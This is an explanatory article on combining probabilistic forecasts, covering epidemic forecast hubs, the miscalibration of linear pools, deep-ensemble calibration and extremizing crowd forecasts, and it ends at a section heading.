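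The hub combined the forecasts one quantile level at a time, so the combined forecast's 0.9 quantile was the mean of all the teams' 0.9 quantiles. This method, quantile averaging, differs from the linear pool, which averages probabilities. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two normal distributions, which have means of 100 and 120 and standard deviations of 10 and 5, respectively. Both methods give a mean of 110. The quantile average has a standard deviation of 7.5, halfway between the two, while the linear pool's is about 12.7 because it includes the disagreement between the forecasts as uncertainty. In short-term epidemic forecasting, simple linear pools have tended to give intervals that are too wide.

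The hub scored forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS), which is the mean of a penalty calculated for each quantile. The penalty is the distance between the quantile and the number later reported, multiplied by 2 × level if the reported number was higher than the quantile and by 2 × (1 − level) otherwise, where "level" is the quantile level. A lower WIS is better.

Suppose a team gives 80, 100 and 130 as its 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 quantiles, and the state reports 120 deaths. The scores for the three quantiles are 2 × 0.25 × 40 = 20, 2 × 0.5 × 20 = 20 and 2 × 0.25 × 10 = 5, and their average, the WIS, is 15. A team that gave 100 for all three quantiles would score 20, its absolute error. The score is in deaths or cases, so large states and the peaks of waves count most in an average.

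### One absurd forecast

Suppose seven teams forecast 180, 190, 200, 210, 220, 230 and 240 deaths. The mean and the median are both 210. If a software error turns the last forecast into 24,000, the mean rises to 3,604, but the median is still 210. Even if three of the seven forecasts had errors like this, the median would stay within the range of the other four.

The median is also an equal-weight rule, since every team counts once regardless of its record. It uses only the order of the forecasts, so moving the highest one further out doesn't change the median.

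Learned weights protect a mean only if the faulty team already has almost no weight. If the team that forecast 24,000 has a weight of 0.02 and the other six share the rest equally, the weighted mean is 681. A weighted median is much less affected, and with the same weights it is 210. It is the forecast at which the running total of the weights, added from the lowest forecast to the highest, first reaches one half.

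Absurd forecasts came from software errors, wrong assumptions and faulty input data. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in training ensembles to forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths*, describe a case from February 2021, when Ohio reported a large batch of earlier deaths. The batch distorted about a third of that week's forecasts, which predicted far more deaths than the state had ever reported. The median forecast remained reasonable, but a trained mean became unreasonable if it gave the distorted forecasts even a little weight.

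Another option is to delete outliers, which the hub's staff did by hand in its first months. This is risky in an epidemic because the outlier may be right. At the start of new waves of cases, at most two teams correctly predicted the exponential growth, and their forecasts looked much like earlier false alarms. A filter strict enough to remove the false alarms could also have removed the only accurate forecasts. The median has a milder version of this problem because it keeps those forecasts but gives them hardly any influence.

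### Early tests of trained weights

In October 2020 the hub's researchers published a first comparison of ensemble methods, *Comparing ensemble approaches for short-term probabilistic COVID-19 forecasts in the U.S.* (Brooks, Ray and colleagues). By then more than 50 groups had contributed over 70 models to the hub. The comparison covered forecasts of deaths and included a trained mean, whose weights minimised the WIS over the latest four weeks of data. Both the median and the trained mean beat the equal mean at nearly every date and horizon, and neither was clearly better than the other. The hub kept the median because it was simpler and more robust.

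Six months later, a trained mean that learned from the teams' full history had the lowest average WIS for both deaths and cases, though the margin for cases was small. Ray and colleagues still did not make it the official forecast. Besides the trouble in Ohio, it tended to overshoot when a wave peaked. In Oklahoma on 11 January 2021, two models held about 80% of the weight for cases, and the trained forecast missed the downturn. The researchers had noticed that most of the weight tended to go to models that continued the recent trend. These models build up good records because their approach works in most weeks, but it fails at a peak.

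The rule they eventually adopted has only one number to fit. It starts from each team's relative WIS, which compares the team with every other team on the forecasts both made. The scale gives a score of 1 to a baseline that expects the latest count to continue, and lower scores are better. If r is a team's relative WIS, its weight is

w = e^(−θr) / (the sum of e^(−θr) over all teams)

The fitted number θ determines how strongly the weights depend on past performance. For three teams with relative scores of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5, θ = 0 gives equal weights, θ = 2 gives weights of 0.57, 0.31 and 0.12, and θ = 10 gives the best team a weight of 0.95. Each week the researchers chose the θ that would have given the combined forecast the lowest WIS over the training period.

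Using separate weights for each forecast horizon slightly improved forecasts one and two weeks ahead but slightly worsened those three and four weeks ahead. Using separate weights for each quantile level made the WIS worse. A likely reason is that estimation error grows with the number of weights.

### The prospective test

Ray and colleagues developed their methods on forecasts from July 2020 to April 2021. On 3 May 2021 they fixed four rules, so that nobody could pick the winner in hindsight, and tested them on forecasts made up to 14 March 2022. Two of the rules were the equal-weight mean and median of all teams' forecasts. The other two were a trained mean and a trained median of forecasts from the ten teams with the best relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks. The researchers also tested the four rules on a similar hub covering 32 European countries.

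The table compares the two trained rules with the equal-weight median, by average WIS.

| Test | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| US, development phase | Trained better | Trained better |
| US, prospective test | Trained worse, by about 2,005 (mean) and 2,387 (median) | Trained better |
| Europe, prospective test | Trained worse | Trained worse |

The equal-weight mean did worse than the equal-weight median in most of the comparisons. The two scored similarly in most weeks, but the mean occasionally failed badly. In the European test, the mean's average WIS for deaths was about 666 worse than the median's.

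The gaps of 2,005 and 2,387 are in weekly cases per state. The test period included the Delta and Omicron waves, when case counts were very high, so a few bad weeks could account for much of the difference. Although medians resist outliers well, the trained median may have done worse than the trained mean because one team held more than half of the weight. In that case, the weighted median is essentially that team's forecast, while the weighted mean still partly reflects the other teams' forecasts.

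Neither kind of rule was reliably calibrated. Combined case forecasts tended to be too low, more so with medians than means, and the intervals for deaths tended to be too narrow.

### Why trained weights helped with deaths but not cases

Deaths follow cases by some weeks, so a model can use recent cases to predict when deaths will start to rise or fall. The best models did this and remained among the best over time. The trained rule gave more weight to a few consistently good models, such as Karlen-pypm and UMass-MechBayes, and it beat the equal-weight median nearly every week.

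Cases have no comparable early signal, and the best models for cases often continued the recent trend. The trained rule still did well for many months because one model, LNQ-ens1, was reliably good. After the LNQ-ens1 team stopped submitting in June 2021, much of the weight moved to Karlen-pypm, whose case forecasts were less stable. In July, Karlen-pypm had by far the best score because it was the only model to predict the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave. It then predicted continued growth as the wave faded, and its score fell to the worst of all the models within a few weeks. The same thing happened in January 2022 with JHUAPL-Bucky, which was one of the few models to predict the rise of Omicron but then overshot near the peak.

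Trained weights respond too late to such reversals. It takes four weeks to learn whether a four-week forecast was right, and the 12-week training period adds to the delay. A model that correctly predicts the start of a wave therefore gains weight just as the wave is about to turn. At local peaks in cases, the trained rules predicted the peak week more accurately than the equal-weight median did, but had much larger errors for the weeks after it. For deaths, training did not make the overshoot worse.

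Once the outcomes were known, Ray and colleagues also calculated the best weights for each week, to see how much weighting could have improved the forecasts. These weights changed so much that one week's were a poor guide to the next week's. As with the shifting relationships in economic forecasting, a longer record would not solve this problem.

The European results probably have another cause. About half of the teams there forecast only a few countries, so choosing the ten best teams overall left many countries with few forecasts to combine. Ray and colleagues suggest including every team or fitting weights separately for groups of countries, but they tested neither.

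In January 2022 the researchers tested retrospectively how limiting the weight of any one team would have changed the forecasts. They tried limits from 0.1, which forces equal weights on ten teams, to 1, which is no limit. For cases, a limit of 0.2 or 0.3 improved the WIS a great deal, mostly around the peaks. For deaths, limits of 0.3 or more made little difference because the trained rule rarely gave one team much weight. The hub then adopted a limit of 0.3. The gain for cases is weaker evidence than the prospective test because the researchers compared the limits after seeing the outcomes. It also had little bearing on the official forecasts, since the hub's main forecast for cases and hospitalisations was an equal-weight median from mid-November 2021, according to *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (Wang, Ngo and colleagues,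 2025).

### Revised data flatter trained weights

Health departments often correct their figures, which can make trained weights look better in a later study than they would have looked at the time. Suppose a state reports 650 deaths for one week, of which 550 happened earlier, and later corrects the figure to 100. At first, a team that forecast 100 seems wrong by 550, and a team that forecast 600 by only 50. After the correction, their errors are 0 and 500. A study that fits weights to the corrected figures will favour the first team even for weeks before the correction, when nobody could have known to do so. Equal weights don't get this advantage because they don't depend on past outcomes.

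Ray and colleagues therefore fitted their weights using only the data available on each forecast date, but scored the final forecasts against data from May 2022. They also repeated the scoring without the forecasts affected by reporting errors (531 of 19,256 combinations of state, date and horizon), and the ranking of the methods did not change.

Some newer studies lack this safeguard. In *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting*, Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues (2026) used final case counts throughout, and they acknowledge that later revisions to the counts could have changed the weights in real use. They tested rules that shift weight towards recently successful models while leaving the others some chance to recover. When they combined ten models over three US waves, three versions of these rules had the lowest average WIS, though an equal-weight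 average remained competitive in several settings.

### Influenza and COVID-19 hubs in 2025 and 2026

CDC also runs FluSight, which collects forecasts of influenza hospital admissions and combines them with an equal-weight median. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) applied the COVID-19 hub's weight formula, with its limit of 0.3, to three influenza seasons. They tried trained medians and trained means with training periods of two, four and six weeks.

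The table gives each rule's WIS divided by that of the equal-weight median. Numbers below 1 mean that training helped.

| Trained rule | National 2022–23 | National 2023–24 | National 2024–25 | States 2022–23 | States 2023–24 | States 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
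| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |

Training helped in 23 of the 36 comparisons, but no trained rule beat the equal-weight median in all six columns. The two-week mean came closest, beating it in five, but in the sixth its score was more than twice as bad as the median's and worse than that of a baseline based on the previous week's count. Frutos and colleagues suggest that short training periods may suit seasons with rapid changes, such as 2024–25, which had several peaks, and longer ones may suit steadier seasons. But nobody knows in advance which kind of season is coming. The teams also change their models from year to year, so the weights must be relearned each season, which leaves the first few weeks without a trained forecast.

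They conclude that the equal-weight median may remain the better choice until one trained rule does well more consistently. The comparison was still under way in February 2026, when Delphi's *Recent scores* (2026), a page from a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, listed a trained mean and a trained median for influenza alongside the official FluSight forecast.

The COVID-19 hub, which now forecasts hospital admissions and emergency department visits, also uses a median, according to CDC's *Behind the Model*. In Europe, the RespiCast hub has combined forecasts of respiratory illness for 26 countries since 2023. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026) reports that over two winters the combined forecast beat the individual models in most countries and weeks, though its intervals were somewhat too narrow.

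Single models may now be a stronger alternative to the combined forecast. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes an AI system that wrote and selected programs to forecast COVID-19 hospitalisations. Fourteen of its strategies beat the hub's official forecast, ten of them by recombining other methods. The comparison was retrospective and covered only three forecast dates. It used data as of 1 May 2025, so the programs may have benefited from corrected figures that the hub did not have.

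The number of forecasts available to combine now varies widely. In early December 2026, FluSight's combined forecast drew on 53 forecasts from 43 groups, according to CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026). In October, the COVID-19 hub had 13 forecasts of hospital admissions but only four of emergency department visits. CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) warns that single models can outperform the combined forecast, especially when it includes few models. A small pool also weakens the median's protection against outliers. The median of four forecasts is the mean of the middle two, so two extremely high forecasts are enough to distort it.

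## Probability of rain: calibrated forecasts whose average is not calibrated

A linear pool, or weighted average, can give wrong probabilities even when every forecast in it is calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting, who worked with forecasts of rain, proved that a weighted average of calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness whenever at least two of the forecasts with positive weight sometimes differ.

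### Four kinds of day

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give a small example with an abstract event, which could be rain. Two specialists each forecast a probability of either 0.25 or 0.75, and the four possible pairs of forecasts are equally common.

| First specialist | Second specialist | Average | Share of these days with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% |
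| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 100% |

Both specialists are calibrated. When the first forecasts 0.25, the second forecasts 0.25 half the time, and then it never rains. The other half of the time, the second forecasts 0.75, and it rains on half of those days. So it rains on 25% of the days when the first specialist forecasts 0.25. The same reasoning applies to the first specialist's forecasts of 0.75 and to both of the second specialist's forecasts.

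The average is not calibrated, because it never rains when the average is 0.25 and always rains when it is 0.75. The two specialists have different evidence, so two forecasts of 0.25 are together a stronger sign of a dry day than either is alone, but their average is still 0.25.

Even so, the average has a better Brier score than either specialist. A calibrated forecast of 0.25 or 0.75 has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The specialists disagree on half of the days, and each is then 0.25 away from the average, so their mean squared distance from the average is ½ × 0.25² = 0.031. Subtracting this from 0.1875 gives the average's Brier score, 0.156. Recalibration, which replaces each value of the average with the observed frequency of rain, turns 0.25 into 0 and 0.75 into 1. Errors then remain only on days with a forecast of 0.5, and the Brier score falls to 0.125.

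Averaging therefore improves the score but makes the forecasts uncalibrated and less sharp. The specialists' forecasts are always 0.25 away from the base rate of 0.5. Their average is 0.25 away on half of the days and equal to the base rate on the rest. The recalibrated average is 0.5 away on half of the days.

### Why changing the weights does not help

*Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (Rahaman and Thiery, 2020) studies neural networks using an identity that also gives a short proof for yes-or-no events. The identity compares a forecast's actual Brier score with the score the forecast implies, which is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) for a forecast of pᵢ. If a calibrated specialist forecasts 0.3, for example, the event happens in 30% of those cases, and the expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A calibrated specialist's actual and implied scores therefore have the same mean.

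Let p be the linear pool of several calibrated forecasts. Its actual squared error equals the members' mean squared error minus their spread, by the identity of Krogh and Vedelsby. Its implied score is the members' mean implied score plus their spread:

p(1 − p) = Σ wᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p)²

The members' actual and implied scores are equal on average, so the pool's actual score is lower than its implied score by twice the mean spread. If the pool were calibrated, its two scores would also be equal on average, so the spread would have to be zero, which happens only if all forecasts with a positive weight always agree. In the four-case example, the pool's actual score is 0.156 and its implied score is 0.219, a difference of 0.0625, which is twice the spread.

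The proof requires only that the weights are positive, add up to one and stay the same for every input, so it holds whether they are equal, hand-set or learned, and however long a record the analyst used to learn them. Different weights can make the miscalibration larger or smaller by changing the spread, but they can't remove it. The sign of the difference also shows that the pool is underconfident. It does better than its own probabilities imply, and a calibrated version would be sharper.

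Input-dependent weights can avoid the problem, though a specialist that is calibrated over all cases need not be calibrated over the cases in which a gate gives it most of the weight. Suppose there are two equally common domains with one specialist each. In its own domain, each specialist gives calibrated forecasts of 0.1 or 0.9, equally often. In the other domain, it always gives the base rate, 0.5. Both specialists are calibrated overall, but their equal-weight average is 0.3 when the event happens 10% of the time and 0.7 when it happens 90% of the time. A gate that always picked the specialist for the current domain would give calibrated forecasts.

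Gneiting and Ranjan extend the theorem to full probability distributions, such as forecasts of tomorrow's temperature. They show that linear pooling tends to widen them, as it did in epidemic forecasting.

Knüppel and Krüger (2021), in *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool*, show that if each forecaster's stated variance is right on average, the pool's variance is too large by twice the expected disagreement. In their basic example, the outcome is the sum of two influences and some noise, all independent and each with a variance of 1. One forecaster observes the first influence and the other observes the second, so each correctly states a variance of 2. The average of their central forecasts has an expected squared error of 1.5, but the pool's variance averages 2.5, because it is the forecasters' own variance of 2 plus their mean disagreement of 0.5.

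In this example, how much the equally weighted forecasters disagree is unrelated to how large the error will be, so the pool has no reason to be less certain when they disagree. Knüppel and Krüger therefore propose moving every distribution to the common mean before averaging. This removes the disagreement and lowers the stated variance to 2, which is still too large, but the excess is halved. Their centred pool outperformed the ordinary linear pool in simulations and on inflation forecasts.

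### The beta-transformed linear pool

Ranjan and Gneiting correct the average by passing it through a curve:

p = B(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ)

B is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution, a curve from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. If both are 1, the average doesn't change. When α and β are equal, values above 1 push the average away from 0.5, which corrects underconfidence, and values below 1 pull it towards 0.5. Unequal values can also correct an average that is generally too high or too low. An analyst can fit α, β and the weights to past cases.

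In the two-domain example, setting both parameters to 5 turns 0.3 into 0.099 and 0.7 into 0.901, which almost matches the true frequencies of 10% and 90%. The four-case example needs a steeper curve because it never rains when the average is 0.25. Setting both parameters to 10 turns 0.25 into 0.009.

Ranjan and Gneiting also use a simulation in which each of two specialists observes one of two independent influences on the event. Gneiting and Ranjan describe its structure, which makes it possible to calculate exactly the best way to combine the two forecasts. The influences, ω₁ and ω₂, are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The event has probability Φ(ω₁ + ω₂), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The first specialist observes only ω₁, so its calibrated forecast is Φ(ω₁/√2), and the second specialist's is Φ(ω₂/√2).

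If both specialists forecast 0.7, the correct combined probability is 0.931. Each specialist has a Brier score of 0.196 over all cases. Averaging their forecasts with equal weights lowers it to 0.169, and combining them optimally lowers it to 0.134. The equal-weight average achieves less than half of the possible improvement, even though both specialists are calibrated and equally accurate.

Ranjan and Gneiting applied the beta-transformed pool to real forecasts of rain, combining statistical forecasts with those of the US National Weather Service. They later cited this work as evidence that nonlinear combination can improve on the linear pool. The theorem applies to any set of calibrated forecasts, so the case for a correction doesn't rest on this dataset, though the gain is larger when the forecasts disagree more. Researchers who combine the judgements of crowds use similar methods to move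 averages closer to 0 or 1.

### What recalibration cannot restore

In the four-case example, recalibrating the average gives the best possible forecast from the two specialists' outputs. This works because it rains equally often for all pairs of outputs with the same average, which usually isn't the case.

In the simulation, forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 have the same average as two forecasts of 0.7. The correct probability is 0.965 for the first pair and 0.931 for the second. A recalibrated average produces the same probability for both pairs because it depends only on their average, 0.7.

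The loss can be larger with specialists. Suppose outputs of 0.9 and 0.5 mean that one specialist is in its domain and the other has no useful information, and the event happens 90% of the time. Two outputs of 0.7 mean that both specialists rely on the same weak evidence, and the event happens 70% of the time. The plain average is 0.7 in both situations. If they are equally common, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.17. Recalibration raises the forecast to 0.8 and lowers the score to 0.16. A rule that used the two outputs separately could lower it to 0.15.

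Charpentier and Fernandes Machado used simulated data with known probabilities to separate error due to miscalibration from error due to lost information. They fitted two models, each of which saw only one of two relevant variables. Both models were nearly calibrated without any correction, but their average was much less well calibrated. Recalibrating several individual models removed nearly all of the error due to miscalibration but barely changed the error due to lost information, which fell substantially when a model saw both variables.

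Recalibration with a curve that never falls also leaves the ranking of cases unchanged, apart from ties, so it cannot improve AUROC or help a doctor decide which patient to see first. A single curve fitted to everyone can still give wrong probabilities for particular groups.

Another problem is that the analyst has to estimate the recalibration curve. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that recalibration with the true frequencies never worsens the expected Brier score or log loss. An estimated curve has no such guarantee, as their test on German credit data shows. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict loan applicants' credit risk. They combined the two models with a simple average and with stacking, here a second logistic regression that took the two models' outputs as its inputs. They then fitted a recalibration curve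 for each model on separate data.

The table gives the log loss on test data before and after recalibration.

| Model | One split, before | One split, after | Mean of 100 splits, before | Mean of 100 splits, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.565 | 0.640 |
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.501 | 0.549 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.496 | 0.601 |
| Stacking | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.504 | 0.589 |

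On the single split, recalibration helped the logistic regression but raised the average's log loss from 0.52 to 0.75. Over 100 random splits, it raised the mean log loss of all four forecasts, including the average. Before recalibration, the average had the lowest mean log loss. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado estimate that miscalibration accounted for only about 0.028 of that loss, so recalibration could have reduced it only slightly.

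The type of curve probably explains much of the damage. They used isotonic regression, which fits a rising staircase whose number of steps depends on the data. If the event happened in none of the cases with the lowest scores, the staircase starts at 0, and a single event among similar new cases greatly increases the log loss. The average's Brier score, which penalizes such mistakes much less, rose only from 0.17 to 0.18 on the single split.

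A flexible correction can match the true frequencies more closely, but it needs more data. Economists have the same problem with estimated weights. With little data, a curve with one or two parameters is safer, and if the average is already nearly calibrated, it may be best not to correct it.

### When averaging improves calibration

Averaging makes forecasts less confident, which helps if they were too confident. Suppose the specialists in the four-case example have the same information as before but forecast 0.1 instead of 0.25 and 0.9 instead of 0.75. Each specialist is now overconfident, because it rains on 25% of the days when that specialist forecasts 0.1. But it never rains when both forecast 0.1 and always rains when both forecast 0.9, so their average is close to calibrated.

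Studies of neural networks usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. Researchers group predictions by confidence, which is the probability a network gives to its most likely answer, and compare the mean confidence in each group with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size, and lower is better. The table gives this error and the Brier score for the two versions of the example.

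| Specialists' forecasts | Calibration error, each specialist | Calibration error, average | Brier score, each specialist | Brier score, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or 0.75 (calibrated) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.1875 | 0.156 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 (overconfident) | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.210 | 0.130 |

The overconfident specialists are worse individually, but their average is better than the calibrated specialists' average on both measures. Calibrating each specialist before averaging would raise the average's Brier score from 0.130 to 0.156.

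Neural networks are often overconfident, which helps explain why averaging them gained a reputation for improving calibration. A deep ensemble combines, with equal weights, the predictions of networks trained separately on the same data, usually with the same design. The networks typically differ only in their random starting values and the order in which they see the data, so they are not specialists in different domains, but the arithmetic of averaging is the same.

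Rahaman and Thiery showed in 2020 that averaging networks' predictions improves calibration only under certain conditions. They trained sets of 30 image classifiers on small datasets, and the averages were consistently less confident than the individual networks. This improved calibration when the networks were overconfident, but worsened it for networks trained with mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. They found the same problem with other ways of producing the networks. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, averaging twenty networks trained with mixup raised the calibration error from about 4.9% to 9.1% with one method and from 3.3% to 5.5% with another.

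Wu and Gales (2021) proved in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that an ensemble of calibrated networks is underconfident. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, the ensemble needed recalibration even when its members were well calibrated, though it could do well with poorly calibrated members.

Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) give more recent figures for four kinds of data in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*. They trained networks with and without weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that limits overfitting. Networks trained without weight decay tend to be more overconfident. The table gives the expected calibration error of a typical member and of the average, first without the penalty and then with the penalty that worked best for a single network.

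| Data | Networks averaged | No penalty, member | No penalty, average | Tuned penalty, member | Tuned penalty, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 4 | 0.058 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| Chemical compounds (NCI1) | 4 | 0.143 | 0.105 | 0.042 | 0.034 |
| Forest cover (Covertype) | 8 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| News articles (AG News) | 8 | 0.103 | 0.029 | 0.045 | 0.020 |

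Averaging reduced the error in all eight comparisons. The error fell most, by about 70%, on photographs and news articles without the penalty. The ensembles were still not perfectly calibrated, and on the chemical data most of the error remained.

Fredsgaard and Schmidt also tested whether it helps to tune the members to improve the average. On CIFAR-10, the penalty that gave the average the lowest log loss was lighter than the best one for a single network. It raised the members' calibration error slightly, from 0.012 to 0.013, but lowered the average's from 0.009 to 0.006, as in the overconfident version of the rain example. On the forest data, the lighter penalty improved accuracy but raised the average's calibration error from 0.001 to 0.004.

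They also tried temperature scaling, a one-parameter form of recalibration that raises each class probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. For a yes-or-no event, this divides the log-odds by T. A T above 1 makes forecasts less confident, and a T below 1 makes them more confident. For example, T = 0.5 turns 0.25 into 0.1. On CIFAR-10, scaling each network separately improved the networks' own calibration but worsened the ensemble's. Fitting a single T to the performance of the whole ensemble worked better on three of the four datasets, but on the chemical data it could make calibration worse.

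Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging the predictions and then fitting a single temperature to the average. With small training sets, this could halve the calibration error compared with an ordinary deep ensemble. More flexible corrections offered no significant advantage, because they overfitted the very small datasets available for calibration.

McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, studied ensembles whose members were well calibrated from the start. They used networks to forecast El Niño and La Niña, the warm and cool phases of a recurring temperature cycle in the tropical Pacific. They worked with simulated climate data, which gave far more examples than the historical record could. Each network took three months of data on sea-surface temperature, ocean heat and wind, and gave probabilities for four temperature categories in each of the next 24 months.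 They trained three ensembles of 100 networks, each on a different span of simulated years, and tested them on separate simulations.

The individual networks were well calibrated. Their averages made better forecasts overall but had a higher calibration error than almost all of their members. The averages were underconfident, mainly in forecasts for the next few months. McAfee and Barnes explain that averaging makes the most likely answer correct more often, but the average's confidence cannot exceed the members' mean confidence. When the members' confidence matches their accuracy, the average's confidence is therefore too low.

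Temperature scaling corrected most of the underconfidence. McAfee and Barnes fitted a separate temperature for each of the 24 monthly lead times, because the underconfidence depended strongly on lead time. After scaling, the ensembles' calibration errors fell within the range of their members' errors.

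## Questions about world events: combining forecasters who know different things

Suppose an event had a probability of 0.5 before anyone looked at the evidence, and two calibrated forecasters now each give it 0.8. If both relied on the same reports, the second forecast adds nothing, and the right combined probability is 0.8. If their evidence is independent given the outcome, it is about 0.94. Moving from even odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8, takes evidence that is four times as likely if the event happens as if it doesn't. Two independent pieces of such evidence raise the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 16/17.

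In both cases, the linear and logarithmic pools give 0.8 for any weights that sum to one, because both forecasts are 0.8. Satopää proves in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* that medians, trimmed means and other rules have the same weakness if their result always lies strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts when forecasters disagree. When calibrated forecasters know different things, no such rule can in practice use all of their information. The arithmetic mean gives the right weight to what everyone knows but too little to what only one forecaster knows. It can therefore work well when forecasters rely on very similar information, as economic forecasters do.

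### How shared information limits extremizing

Extremizing pushes a combined probability towards 0 or 1, usually by multiplying its log-odds by a factor a > 1. This is the same as temperature scaling with T = 1/a. For example, a = 2 turns 0.8 into 0.941.

The right factor depends on how much information the forecasters share. If the prior is 0.5, each forecaster's log-odds are the sum of a contribution from common evidence and a contribution from private evidence. The ideal combination counts the common contribution once and adds up all the private ones, assuming that the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. If a fraction f of the average log-odds comes from common evidence, the right factor for n forecasters is

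a = f + n(1 − f)

The table applies this to forecasters who all say 0.8.

| Share of log-odds from common evidence | Factor, two forecasters | Probability, two forecasters | Factor, five forecasters | Probability, five forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.800 | 1 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.821 | 1.4 | 0.874 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.889 | 3 | 0.985 |
| 0% | 2 | 0.941 | 5 | 0.999 |

Analysts can't determine f from the forecasts alone, and f also varies between questions. They usually fit one factor to past questions and accept that it will be too large for some questions and too small for others.

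The formula also assumes a prior of 0.5. Suppose the prior is 0.1 and two forecasters with independent evidence each say 0.2. Each forecaster's evidence multiplies the odds by 2.25, so the right answer is 0.36. Extremizing with a factor of 2 instead lowers the forecast to 0.06. Satopää and Ungar (2015), who study forecasts of quantities, therefore define extremizing as moving the average away from the marginal mean, which for a yes-or-no event is the base rate.

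### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) uses data from a tournament supported by IARPA, a US agency that funds intelligence research. In the tournament's first year, 1,973 people made forecasts on questions about international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. There were 102 questions, of which 87 resolved, and the average participant attempted 47.

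Baron and colleagues looked for the factor that gave the lowest Brier score on the 80 questions with two possible answers. Participants had rated their own expertise on each question, so the researchers could compare the more and less expert halves.

| Forecasters | Combination | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
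| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

They chose and scored the factors on the same questions, so the improvements are somewhat overstated. But they fitted only one number, and leaving out any single question barely changed it.

The mean needs a larger factor than the median because forecasts near 0 or 1 can miss by more toward the middle of the scale than toward the end. Suppose the best estimate is 0.9, and three forecasters' log-odds are too low by 2, exactly right and too high by 2. Their probabilities are 0.55, 0.9 and 0.985, so the median is 0.9 but the mean is 0.81.

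The median needs extremizing too, and Baron and colleagues attribute this to individual forecasters' missing information. A forecaster who knows that other evidence exists has reason to hedge towards 0.5. A group that collectively holds much of that evidence should hedge less, but averaging keeps the individual hedging in the combined forecast. The more expert forecasters were presumably missing less information, and their forecasts needed smaller extremizing factors, as this explanation predicts.

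A companion study, *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), used forecasts from more than 1,300 experts. Its method averages the forecasters' log-odds and then extremizes the result, using a single parameter to limit overfitting. Averaging log-odds makes the errors more symmetric, and Baron and colleagues found that extremizing the mean log-odds did slightly better on their own data than extremizing the mean probability.

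### Weighting forecasters by skill

Baron and colleagues also found that weighting forecasters by their self-rated expertise, with no weight for the lowest ratings, improved the Brier score. The table suggests that expertise mattered less than extremizing. Before extremizing, the mean forecast of the more expert half scored only 0.009 better than that of the less expert half. After extremizing, the less expert half did better, possibly because its members differed more in what they knew.

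Past performance can be a stronger guide than self-ratings. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) compares members of the public with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, on the same questions. The median forecast of about eight superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.111, while the median forecast of about 49 members of the public scored 0.145. Using the mean instead barely changed the superforecasters' score (0.112) but raised the public's to 0.159.

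*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares averaging all thirty forecasts on a question with averaging only the ten or twenty that rank highest on some indicator of quality. Indicators of a forecaster's general quality were consistently more useful than those for a single forecast. Requiring forecasters to have some track record before ranking them helped, but making the requirement stricter added less.

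### Trimmed pools

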